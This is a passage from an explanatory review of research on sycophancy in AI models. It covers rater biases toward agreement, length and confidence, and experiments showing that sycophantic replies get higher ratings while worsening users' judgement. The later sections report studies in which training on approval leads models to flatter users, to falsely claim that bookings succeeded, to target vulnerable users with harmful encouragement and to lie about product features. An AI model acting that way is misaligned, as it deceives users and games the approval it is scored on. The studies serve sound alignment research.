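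The weights are still correlations, and an unlabelled feature may be the real cause of raters' preferences. Errors in a label usually shrink its weight, and a language model's judgments of accuracy are often wrong, while word counts are exact. These regressions therefore probably understate how much raters value accuracy compared with length.

### Agreement and truth

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, applied this method to 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which paid workers chose the more helpful reply. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features. The resulting regression correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

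Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which reply raters preferred, though not always the strongest. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed a reply's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favored truthful replies, all else being equal, and this preference conflicts with the first only when the user is wrong.

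To study that conflict, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic replies, because they were the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts and the bare corrections gave no reasons. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

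Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections to the sycophantic replies, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They could not look anything up, so some of their mistakes may have come from ignorance rather than a preference for agreement.

Users are often right, so a high rate of agreement among winning replies isn't necessarily a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 study from Meta, therefore had a language model judge both how much each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how often the more agreeable reply won minus how often the less agreeable one did, in percentage points.

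| Dataset | Who judged | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers acting as the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In many pairs, both replies agreed with the user equally. When they differed, raters preferred the more agreeable reply about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The 59% figure is close to the invented 60% in the muscle example, but it includes many cases in which agreeing was correct.

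The Meta team concludes that these data don't support the claim that raters generally like flattery. But Arena users who were wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter favoured the more validating reply by a wide margin (last column), an exception that matters for personal advice.

Raters might also prefer agreeable replies because those replies differ in some other way, such as length. *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment with people who had taken part in an earlier preference study, controlled for length and found that raters were still more likely to choose more sycophantic replies, although the association was weaker.

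### Confidence

Raters can also mistake a confident tone for accuracy. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers mark errors in replies and another score the same replies for overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, and much more than factual errors did.

The researchers then added hidden instructions that made models answer either assertively or cautiously, and checked a sample of the replies for factual errors. Crowdworkers missed more factual errors when the reply was assertive. They also reported more errors in cautious replies than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer.

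Assertiveness and quality scores had a correlation of 0.68 across all the replies. Part of this correlation may exist because good replies sound more assertive, so the experiment with hidden instructions is better evidence of bias. The main weakness of that experiment is that the researchers acted as their own experts. The models also date from 2023, and people may have become more wary of confident chatbots since then.

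### Length, formatting and warmth

More recent evidence comes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), where users compare anonymous replies to their own prompts. Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026), in *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, analysed about 128,000 of these comparisons from 2024 and 2025. A language model scored every reply for accuracy from 0 to 10. The table gives the chance that a user with average tastes picks the first of two otherwise equal replies. The last two rows are calculated from the published weights.

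| First reply | Second reply | First reply wins |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 7 | Accuracy of 3 | 73% |
| One standard deviation longer | Shorter | 60% |
| Accuracy of 10 | Accuracy of 7 | 57% |
| Contains a table | No table | 54% |
| Positive tone | No positive tone | 51% |
| Tentative wording | No tentative wording | 48% |

Accuracy has the largest effect overall, which is good evidence that users' votes carry real information. But voters mostly punish bad answers and are much less sensitive to the difference between a good answer and a perfect one. A company with a strong model could therefore gain more votes by lengthening its replies than by removing their last errors.

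Tastes also vary. An estimated 42% of users prefer the reply without the table, and 9% prefer shorter replies. About 16% appear to give accuracy no weight, though Fradkin and colleagues note that mistakes by the language model that scored accuracy may explain part of the variation.

LMSYS (2024), the group then running Arena, tried to remove such effects from the site's rankings by introducing "style control", which adds length and formatting to the regression that ranks the models. Arena reported that length was the dominant style factor. In a later version described in LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the weight on length was about eight times the weight on headings, the next largest formatting effect. Positive replies did slightly better and negative or neutral ones slightly worse. Style control leaves the votes unchanged, so a company that trains on the raw votes still trains on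 the preference for length.

Raters can be right to prefer longer replies, because a longer reply may answer more of the question. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, studied PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people rated replies to their own prompts on a scale from 1 to 100. A reply one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher, other measured features being equal. Lists and headings added 1.9 points, and refusals or disclaimers subtracted 2.1. Half of the replies had 57 words or fewer, so a longer one may well have contained something useful.

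But the participants also perceived longer replies as more factual and informative. That impression had almost no relationship with the density of names and numbers, the researchers' rough measure of factual content. Before the chats, participants rated factual, informative replies as one of their highest priorities, so someone who wants facts may end up rewarding length.

These effects vary in strength across datasets. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen replies in HH-RLHF averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940, and that polite phrases were almost equally common in both. The evidence that raters reward warmth is weaker than the evidence for length or confidence, but it comes mostly from ordinary requests, and warmth may matter more to someone who has just had a bad day at work.

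### Moving a bias instead of removing it

Training magnifies whatever a reward model scores highly, so developers often try to correct known biases. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Bias Substitution* that correcting one bias made another problem worse.

They first measured how strongly five public reward models favoured longer replies. Among replies to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length was 0.17 for an older model and between −0.06 and 0.13 for four newer ones. The newer models' bias was fairly weak, and one slightly favoured shorter replies. An independent audit that Lamparth and colleagues describe found that one of the newer models also gave higher scores for triple spaces between words and for invented quotations from named officials.

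They then used that reward model to train a small Llama model, subtracting points for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a reply. They compared the strongest penalty with no penalty, repeating each training run four times.

| After training | No length penalty | Strong length penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of reply | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated in its answers | 80% | 84% |
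| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Correct answers to multiple-choice questions | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened the replies as intended, but the model became more confident and was wrong more often on open questions. Training without the penalty left its confidence and accuracy almost unchanged, so the penalty caused the difference. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have concluded that the penalty worked.

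The researchers call this reward bias substitution. They think it happens because doubts and qualifications take up words. Other studies have found that reward models score confident wording higher, so dropping the qualifications shortens the response and may even earn reward. The researchers didn't test this explanation directly, and the result comes from one small model and one reward model. The size of the fall in accuracy is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 29% to 52% for the strong-penalty figure.

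A length penalty might also encourage sycophancy. The same paper analysed 14,375 AI replies to people whom Reddit users had judged at fault in a personal dispute. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, perhaps because disagreement needs more explanation. But in the training experiment, the penalty did not significantly change how often the model abandoned a correct answer under pressure from the user.

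Developers can't detect substitution by testing a corrected reward model only on a fixed set of old replies, because training leads the assistant to write different ones. Lamparth and colleagues recommend training an assistant with the corrected reward, or using it to select the best of many replies, and then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without creating or worsening another.

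### Someone else's chat or one's own

Sharma and colleagues expected their crowdworkers to judge more reliably because the crowdworkers did not hold the misconceptions. But annotators may hurry and rely on features that are quick to judge, such as fluency and confidence, and they know little about the user's circumstances.

Without that context, an annotator might misjudge whether a reply would comfort the woman with the angry manager. In a small test in *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), human judges agreed on the better reply for 94% of ordinary prompts but only 40% of prompts adapted to a particular user. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) compared the emotions writers said they had expressed in posts with the emotions outsiders saw in them. Agreement ranged from 0 to 0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

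Users know whether a reply comforted them, but they also have beliefs and self-respect to protect. Practical details of the product may also influence them. The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes how Scale AI's leaderboard, on which people compare replies during their own chats, corrects for loading time, length and formatting. Payment doesn't neatly separate users from other raters, because PRISM's participants were recruited crowdworkers but wrote their own prompts.

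The Meta figures give some support to Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that sycophancy is worse when people judge their own chats. Arena's users favored validating replies to invalid moral or interpersonal claims much more strongly than the annotators in the other two datasets did. However, the datasets also differ in prompts, models and instructions, any of which could explain the gap.

A direct comparison needs both kinds of rater to judge the same replies. *How Stylistic Similarity Shapes Preferences in Dialogue Dataset* (2025) came close by having outside annotators answer the same questions about a dialogue as its user did. But it examined whether the two speakers had similar styles, not whether users prefer replies that support their mistakes. To test for sycophancy, researchers could show people who hold a false belief and people who don't the same two replies, one correcting the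 belief and one agreeing with it, and compare how often each group picks the agreeing one.

### Choices without a follow-up

Even the same person may choose differently a few days later. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same reply 68% of the time. They made the same choice 74% of the time when they had originally found one reply much better and 59% when they had found it slightly better.

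Those participants were rereading the replies, not reporting what happened after they followed one. The votes and ratings analysed here have the same limit. Even a perfect regression on them could show only that people in the woman's position choose the reply that takes their side, not whether that reply helped them.

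## Experiments with people who use sycophantic assistants

Researchers can randomly assign people different kinds of reply, ask them to rate the reply they received, and measure its effect on something else, such as whether they intend to apologise.

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments of this kind with 2,405 people. The paper first compares how often AI models and people take an advice-seeker's side.

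### How often models side with the user

The comparison used 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with an answer from a professional columnist or a popular answer from Reddit. Eleven AI models answered the same requests, and a language model labelled whether each answer explicitly endorsed what the person had done or planned to do. The human answers did so 39% of the time. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) list rates of 77% to 94% for the individual models in an earlier version of the paper, with an average of 87%.

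The models endorsed users 87% of the time and people did 39% of the time, a difference of 48 percentage points. In relative terms, the models endorsed users over 120% more often. However, the *Science* paper describes models as affirming users "49% more often than humans", and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* likewise calls a model "49 percent more likely" to affirm the user.

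These rates exclude answers that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly rejected the action. Such answers made up more than half of every model's answers and about two-thirds of the human ones. When all answers are counted, people explicitly endorsed the user 12% of the time and GPT-5 39%. Two small models did so about as often as people.

Cheng and colleagues also tested the models on 2,000 Reddit posts about personal disputes, selected because the top comment said the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The human rate of siding with the poster is 0% only because of how the posts were selected. On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as deceiving someone, the models' endorsement rate averaged 47%, but there were no human answers for comparison.

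In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science*, Meng (2026) objected that strangers' comments may poorly represent real social life, where people also flatter one another. In *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single human baseline is right, because people use AI as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider. They chose judges with no stake in the dispute, and got similar results with paid online workers. They left open whether a friend would be as indulgent as a chatbot.

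### Higher ratings and fewer apologies

In one experiment, 804 people each read one of four disputes adapted from Reddit and imagined being its poster. In one dispute, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is six weeks pregnant, although his brother's wife had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. Participants then read an AI reply that either took their side or told them they were in the wrong. Reddit users had blamed the poster in all four disputes, but participants did not know this.

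Another 800 people each recalled a conflict from their own lives, such as leaving a sibling out of a party, and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. Both versions of the chatbot ran on GPT-4o with instructions to be polite and empathic. One was also told to treat the user's actions as reasonable and morally acceptable, and the other to treat them as unreasonable and morally unacceptable.

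Participants then answered questions on seven-point scales, except for trust, which they rated from 0 to 7. The measure of willingness to repair the conflict combined three items, on whether they should apologise, do something to make things better and change something about themselves. The table shows how much higher or lower the average was with the sycophantic version than with the critical version. Percentages are relative to the critical version's average.

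| Measure | Imagined conflict, one reply | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.42 points (+9%) | +0.46 points (+9%) |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +0.27 (+6%) | +0.43 (+8%) |
| Trust in the AI's integrity | +0.29 (+6%) | +0.45 (+9%) |
| Wish to use it again | +0.54 (+13%) | +0.61 (+13%) |
| Belief in having been in the right | +2.04 (+62%) | +1.04 (+25%) |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −1.45 (−28%) | −0.49 (−10%) |

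The differences in points are easier to interpret than the percentages, which depend on how the researchers number the scale. If the seven options were numbered 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, the 25% in the last column would be about 33% for the same answers.

In the live chats, users rated the sycophantic version's quality higher than the critical version's by about a third of a standard deviation, as estimated from the published confidence intervals. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random user of the sycophantic version would give a higher rating than a random user of the critical one about 59% of the time. That is close to the 60/40 split in the muscle example, which strong training turned into near-constant agreement. Each participant saw only one version, so a side-by-side choice might give a different result.

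Participants in the imagined disputes also wrote a message to the other person. About 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one.

Participants got one version or the other at random, so the replies caused both the better ratings and the lower willingness to repair. A company that looked only at the ratings would have released the sycophantic version. Therapy clients who answer every questionnaire cheerfully can create a false link between satisfaction and recovery. Every participant here also answered both sets of questions, but that habit can't explain why ratings rose while willingness to repair fell. However, the results are averages, so they don't show that the people who gave the highest ratings became the least willing to apologise.

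Participants' ratings also changed without a significant change in the reply's effect on them. In the remaining experiment, 801 people read the same kinds of reply, and the researchers told some of them that a person had written it. These participants rated the reply's quality about 0.6 points higher and trusted the writer's integrity about 1.1 points more. But neither the supposed author nor a warm, chatty style significantly changed how far the reply shifted participants' belief that they were right or their willingness to make amends.

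The sycophantic replies may have worked partly by leaving out the other person's perspective. In the live chats, fewer than 10% of sycophantic replies suggested considering that perspective, and the critical version suggested it much more often.

### Intentions are immediate self-reports too

A few minutes after the chat, Cheng and colleagues measured participants' willingness to apologise. They used the same kind of question as for the ratings, so this measure is also an immediate self-report. Someone whom a chatbot has just scolded may want to look considerate, agree that they should apologise, and then never do it, and someone who leaves the chat feeling vindicated may apologise the next morning.

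The messages are the closest the researchers came to measuring behaviour. They show that the reply affected what people wrote as well as the numbers they chose. But the recipients were fictional, and the instructions asked participants to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, which invited them to repeat the verdict they had just read. Studying actual apologies and relationships requires following people for weeks, as Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues have since done in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying Over Time*.

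Even so, the experiments show that a rating can miss a change that another question in the same questionnaire detects, or suggest the opposite change. A company could easily add such a question to its own surveys, although it would still be measuring what people say straight after a chat.

Participants may also have guessed what the researchers expected. After eight turns with a chatbot that insisted they had behaved badly, they could easily suspect that the study tested whether the chatbot changed their minds. Each person saw only one version, which made the comparison harder to guess, and the researchers explained it only at the end. In Mummolo and Peterson's large survey experiments, even telling participants the hypothesis barely changed the results, which suggests that such guesses had little effect here.

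According to Stanford (2026), users in the study could not tell when the AI was being too agreeable. The earlier version of the paper has only weak evidence for this. When participants described the chatbot in their own words, 7% of those with the sycophantic version and 8% of those with the critical one called it objective or unbiased. These similar figures are consistent with users not noticing the sycophancy, but more than 90% of participants in both groups did not mention objectivity.

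### When the user was right

Lower confidence is an improvement only if the person was in the wrong. The Reddit verdicts support that assumption for the imagined disputes, though a participant could reasonably disagree with them. The live chats had no such verdicts. Cheng and colleagues deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, and the critical chatbot condemned everyone. Some participants had presumably behaved well. For them, a low rating for the critical version was accurate, and their greater willingness to apologise was a mistake.

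The live experiment also lacked a group that had no chat. Participants' belief in having been right averaged about 5.2 with the sycophantic version and 4.2 with the critical one. If people who had no chat would also have averaged 5.2, the critical version caused the entire difference. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval. They also report that GPT-4o and GPT-5, without special instructions, endorsed users in these conversations about as often as the sycophantic version did. The sycophantic version was therefore realistic, but this doesn't show how its effect compares with having no chat.

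### Political opinions and overconfidence

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a similar conflict between enjoyment and judgement in three experiments with 3,285 people. Participants gave their opinion on a political topic and said how certain they were, then talked to a randomly assigned chatbot. Sycophantic chatbots made people's opinions more extreme and made them more certain of those opinions. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that these chatbots also strengthened people's belief that they were better than average, and that people enjoyed them because of the validation.

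Here too, the size of the effect depends on which chatbots are compared. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that Rathje and colleagues found no effect of standard models on political attitudes. The shifts came from chatbots explicitly instructed to agree or disagree.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, explain how agreement can raise confidence without bringing anyone closer to the truth. They use a classic puzzle in which people see the numbers 2, 4, 6 and have to discover the rule behind them. Suppose someone guesses "even numbers that go up by two" when the rule is "any increasing numbers". An assistant that adopts the guess may offer 8, 10, 12, which fits both the guess and the real rule, so the person becomes more confident without discovering the mistake. An example such as 1, 5, 20 would have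 exposed it, because it fits the real rule but not the guess. The person would probably call both examples helpful.

### Adding an ordinary assistant

Two studies from 2026 included an assistant with ordinary behaviour, and their results limit what one can infer from comparing a flattering assistant with a critical one.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned 200 people to discuss three policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of four versions of the same model. One version had no special instructions, one put accuracy above agreement, and two were sycophantic to different degrees. The researchers separately tested each version on factual questions while a simulated user pressed it to accept a wrong answer.

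| Version | Correct under pressure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy first | 81.9% |
| Ordinary | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% |

On five-point scales, participants gave the accuracy-first version an average of 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, against 4.41 and 4.26 for the ordinary one. They also found it less respectful, although it had been instructed to be respectful. The sycophantic versions scored neither better nor worse than the ordinary one, so the ratings did not reveal that one of them abandoned the truth in most of the factual tests.

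Because the participants were discussing opinions, they had little opportunity to notice, and the study doesn't show that people prefer wrong answers. Naveed and Fain add that the accuracy-first version may have lost points for its tone, which they didn't vary separately. With about 50 people per version, they could also have missed a modest preference for extra flattery.

Results on the second measures were less alarming than those in the *Science* paper. Participants changed their opinion in 36% to 39% of discussions, whichever version they used. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-first version and 3.6% with the ordinary one, but this difference became uncertain after the researchers corrected for testing many outcomes. Another 198 people used the four versions to revise emails, and an automated grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final drafts.

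Conlon and Schwardmann offer the strongest evidence against a general conflict between ratings and good judgement. Their 1,510 participants each faced ten of 30 decisions, most with real money at stake, such as how much to invest or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. For each decision, participants said which way they were leaning and were then randomly assigned to decide without a chat, after a chat with an ordinary assistant or after a chat with a more sycophantic one. Everyone made at least three decisions under each condition. The second measure was therefore an actual choice, and the researchers could compare each assistant with no chat.

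The ordinary assistant was sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. Without a chat, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions differed by about 1.03 standard deviations. Even so, chatting with the ordinary assistant reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and made answers to questions with a correct solution slightly more accurate. With the more sycophantic assistant, which supported the user's leaning in 77% of the considerations it raised, the gap was about the same as with no chat. Of 249 researchers who had predicted the ordinary assistant's effect, 82% expected it to widen the gap.

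The ratings matched the direction of the decisions. Participants found the more sycophantic assistant 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later task. These differences are tiny, and the last is only weak evidence, but they show that users don't always reward extra flattery.

The type of problem may explain much of the disagreement with Cheng and colleagues. Most people would welcome a fact that changes their answer to a tax calculation, because their self-respect doesn't depend on it, but someone asking whether they hurt their sister has more to lose from an honest reply. The studies also compared different ranges of assistant behavior, since Conlon and Schwardmann tested nothing more critical than an ordinary assistant. Together, the studies suggest that approval rises as an assistant goes from critical to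 about as agreeable as current products, and then levels off. If so, training on ratings would do little to make current assistants more sycophantic, but it would work against attempts to make them more candid.

### When flattery costs trust

Some kinds of flattery lower ratings. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people talk to a model that was either complimentary or neutral, and that either kept its position or moved towards the user's. Moving towards the user's position made the complimentary model seem less authentic and reduced trust in it, but had the opposite effect for the neutral model.

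In *Flattering to Deceive* (2024), a study of 100 people, the sycophantic model gave false answers that matched users' beliefs. Users trusted it only 58% of the time during the task, and their reported trust fell, while reported trust rose in the comparison group. People's reports of trust therefore matched their behaviour on factual questions, which is evidence that such reports are informative.

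However, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Without Understanding*, cite studies in which praise from a computer improved people's opinion of it even when they knew the praise was insincere. If Sun and Wang's result holds more widely, training on ratings could lead assistants to stop complimenting users but keep agreeing with them, which would make sycophancy harder to notice.

Agreement in a neutral tone is already common. According to Stanford, the models in Cheng and colleagues' study rarely said outright that the user was right. One user asked about having spent two years pretending to their girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model replied, "Your actions, while unconventional, seem to stem from a genuine desire" to understand the relationship. A user could easily mistake that for an impartial assessment and rate it as one.

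## Training experiments that score approval and outcome separately

Most of the sycophantic assistants in those experiments flattered people because researchers had instructed them to. Other researchers have tested whether a model develops such habits when its training rewards approval. They train the model on a person's approval, then score it on something that person could not see or did not yet know, such as whether a booking went through or a television has the promised resolution.

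If the approval and outcome scores both rise, approval was a usable guide. If approval rises while the outcome stays flat or gets worse, the model has learned to please people without helping them. Researchers have to know the true outcome of every conversation, so they mostly use invented customers or questions that have an answer key.

### Simulated users who reward the wrong thing

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained a small Llama model on thumbs-style ratings from users simulated by other language models. The Llama model had already had safety training and initially behaved well in nearly all conversations. In each round, the simulated users rated their chats with the model, and training made replies like the well-rated ones more likely.

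| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | No mention of an error | To claim that the booking had succeeded |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A pleasant experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with extreme views |

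The booking task separates approval from outcome most clearly. The user could not see the tool's error message, so they approved of a booking that did not exist. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, and again in larger models from Google.

This result is not very surprising if every user rewards harm, so in the therapy-style conversations the researchers made most users rate sensibly and only a few reward harmful encouragement. A short background text implied that these few were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice, even when they made up only 2% of users. This still happened when the text did not describe them as gullible.

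The earlier formula for the best possible model suggests why so few are enough. It applies to each prompt separately, and here the prompt includes the user's background. The highest-scoring reply to a dependent user is the same whether such users make up 2% of the population or all of it. A small share only gives the model fewer examples to learn from. (Williams and colleagues used a different training algorithm, but its reward also depends on the individual conversation.)

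Such targeting is hard to notice. If 2% of users are vulnerable, someone who reads 100 randomly chosen chats has a 13% chance of seeing none of theirs. On standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored no worse than the original.

Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This barely reduced the harm in therapy-style conversations but improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer could easily have thought the problem was fixed. They also used a separate model to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking task the model stopped falsely claiming to have made bookings and instead began to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

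The researchers wrote the bias into the simulated users, and they call the set-up for advice on harmful actions unrealistic. They argue that the 2% result needs only a small minority of real users to reward harmful replies. This is plausible, since someone craving a drug might well click thumbs-up on permission to take it. But real users rarely rate anything, and their messages may reveal their vulnerabilities less clearly than a background text does. The experiment shows what training can do with such users when the model can recognise them, but not how many there are. The 2024 models were also much weaker than current assistants.

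Training on a simulated user's ratings can also work as intended. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a small assistant against several simulated users, using either the user's ratings or an outside judge's as the reward. Every trained version met more requirements on a checklist than the original did. However, a checklist covers only what a reply contains, so it doesn't measure what happens to the person who follows it.

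### Approval and correctness after RLHF

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured approval with real people. They trained models to answer questions about long stories or to write programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program, and the researchers checked their verdicts against the correct ones. For the stories, they compared a reward model trained on judgments of similar answers with one trained on Arena votes.

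| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. The story questions had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than random guessing.

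The result became a standard example of RLHF going wrong, but a later check weakened it considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that it cut the stories so short that, in about 86–88% of cases, the remaining text lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward model was given none of the story. A model trained under those conditions can learn to sound convincing, but it has little chance of learning to answer correctly.

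The critics then repaired the version that used Arena votes. They used a newer model, gave it and the reward model the full stories, and let it reason before answering. During training, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward rose too. They did not repeat the human evaluation or test the other reward model. For the programs, they found a milder version of the same fault, with roughly a third of the problem descriptions cut off. Wen and colleagues told them that limited information was part of the design, because human evaluators face it too.

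So the experiment is weak evidence about RLHF in general, but it illustrates what can happen when the approver can't check the answer. A reward model that scores replies to the woman with the angry manager can't check her account either. The repaired version of the experiment suggests that approval and correctness can rise together when the necessary facts are available. The critics accept that training on users' own feedback can reward a model for misleading them. One of the critics, Carroll, also co-led the study with simulated users.

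### Rating a shopping adviser after the purchase

One possible remedy is to ask for the rating later, once people know more. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with a chatbot that advises shoppers.

In one example, a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution and wants the cheapest one. Options A and C both have 8K and cost $1,860 and $1,438. Option B costs $1,010, but its description does not give the resolution. The adviser can read the descriptions, but the shopper has to ask.

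The researchers score each purchase by its true utility. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an item without the required feature scores −1. Buying an item with the feature scores the price of the cheapest such item divided by the price paid, so C scores 1 and A scores 1,438/1,860, or 0.77.

The adviser learns from comparisons between two chats. With hindsight feedback, each comparison works like this:

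1. A simulated shopper, played by a larger language model, talks to the chatbots of two stores.
2. The shopper decides what to buy, if anything.
3. A language model simulates the consequence by revealing whether the item meets the requirement.
4. The shopper says which store gave better service, and training makes replies like that store's more likely.

With immediate feedback, the shopper picks a store without learning whether the purchase was suitable. An adviser trained on this feedback told the shopper that B had 8K resolution, and the shopper bought B. An adviser trained on hindsight feedback recommended C.

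The table gives the averages for one of the models Liang and colleagues trained. They rescaled the satisfaction ratings to run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After a simulated consequence | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| The same, simulated by a smaller model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71% of shoppers bought something unsuitable. Those shoppers would have been better off buying nothing, yet their ratings were almost perfect. Training directly on the comparisons, without a reward model, produced a somewhat less negative average (−0.51). Tests with restaurant recommendations and course advice showed the same pattern.

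Hindsight helps because an immediate rating depends on what the shopper expects, and the adviser can raise those expectations by exaggerating. The simulated consequence depends on the item, not on the adviser's claims about it, so exaggerating no longer raises the rating.

People need to see more of the future when the consequences last longer. A television's resolution is clear as soon as someone switches it on, but the effects of job advice may take months to appear. Liang and colleagues prove that the possible error in comparing two assistants shrinks exponentially as the period of hindsight grows. If each day matters 90% as much as the day before, a rating given a week after the chat leaves out 43% (0.9⁸) of the total weight, while one given after 30 days leaves out about 4%.

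### Real people and the same adviser

The researchers also recruited 200 people online and randomly assigned each to an adviser trained with one of the two kinds of feedback. Participants received a requirement, chose questions for the adviser from a short menu, decided whether to buy an item, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers could return their purchase.

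| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the reveal | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the reveal | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returns | 64% | 23% |

With about 100 people per adviser, the gap of 0.05 in the first row could easily be due to chance. A company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer either adviser, even though most of one adviser's customers had regrets.

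The first ratings still correlated significantly with true utility for the adviser trained with hindsight, but not for the other adviser. So a rating may be informative about one assistant and nearly useless about another that has learned to earn high ratings.

The researchers assigned the requirement, so they could score each purchase exactly. But participants didn't spend their own money or live with the product, and the reveal came within a five-minute study. The human study therefore tests the effect of a hidden fact, not of a lasting outcome.

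### Indifference to truth

An adviser that makes false claims might be confused about the facts, or its claims might no longer depend on them. The same group tried to distinguish these explanations in *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). The title refers to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of bullshit as speech without regard for truth.

The experiment varied what the adviser knew about the cheapest item. When the item's description showed that it lacked the feature the shopper wanted, the adviser still claimed the item had it 11.8% of the time before training on immediate satisfaction and 67.9% of the time afterwards. When the description did not mention the feature, the rate rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. More than 80% of the trained adviser's replies received the highest satisfaction rating.

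The researchers also put the facts to the model as multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it gave to each statement being true. Their index of indifference is

1 − |r|

where r is the correlation between those probabilities and the model's claims to the user. If the claims follow the probabilities closely, the index is near 0. If the two are unrelated, it is 1. A model that always asserted the opposite of what it rated likely would also score near 0, because a consistent liar still keeps track of the truth.

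Training raised the index by about 0.29. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the facts, though not much more confused about them. If they are right, teaching an assistant more facts would not fix the problem.

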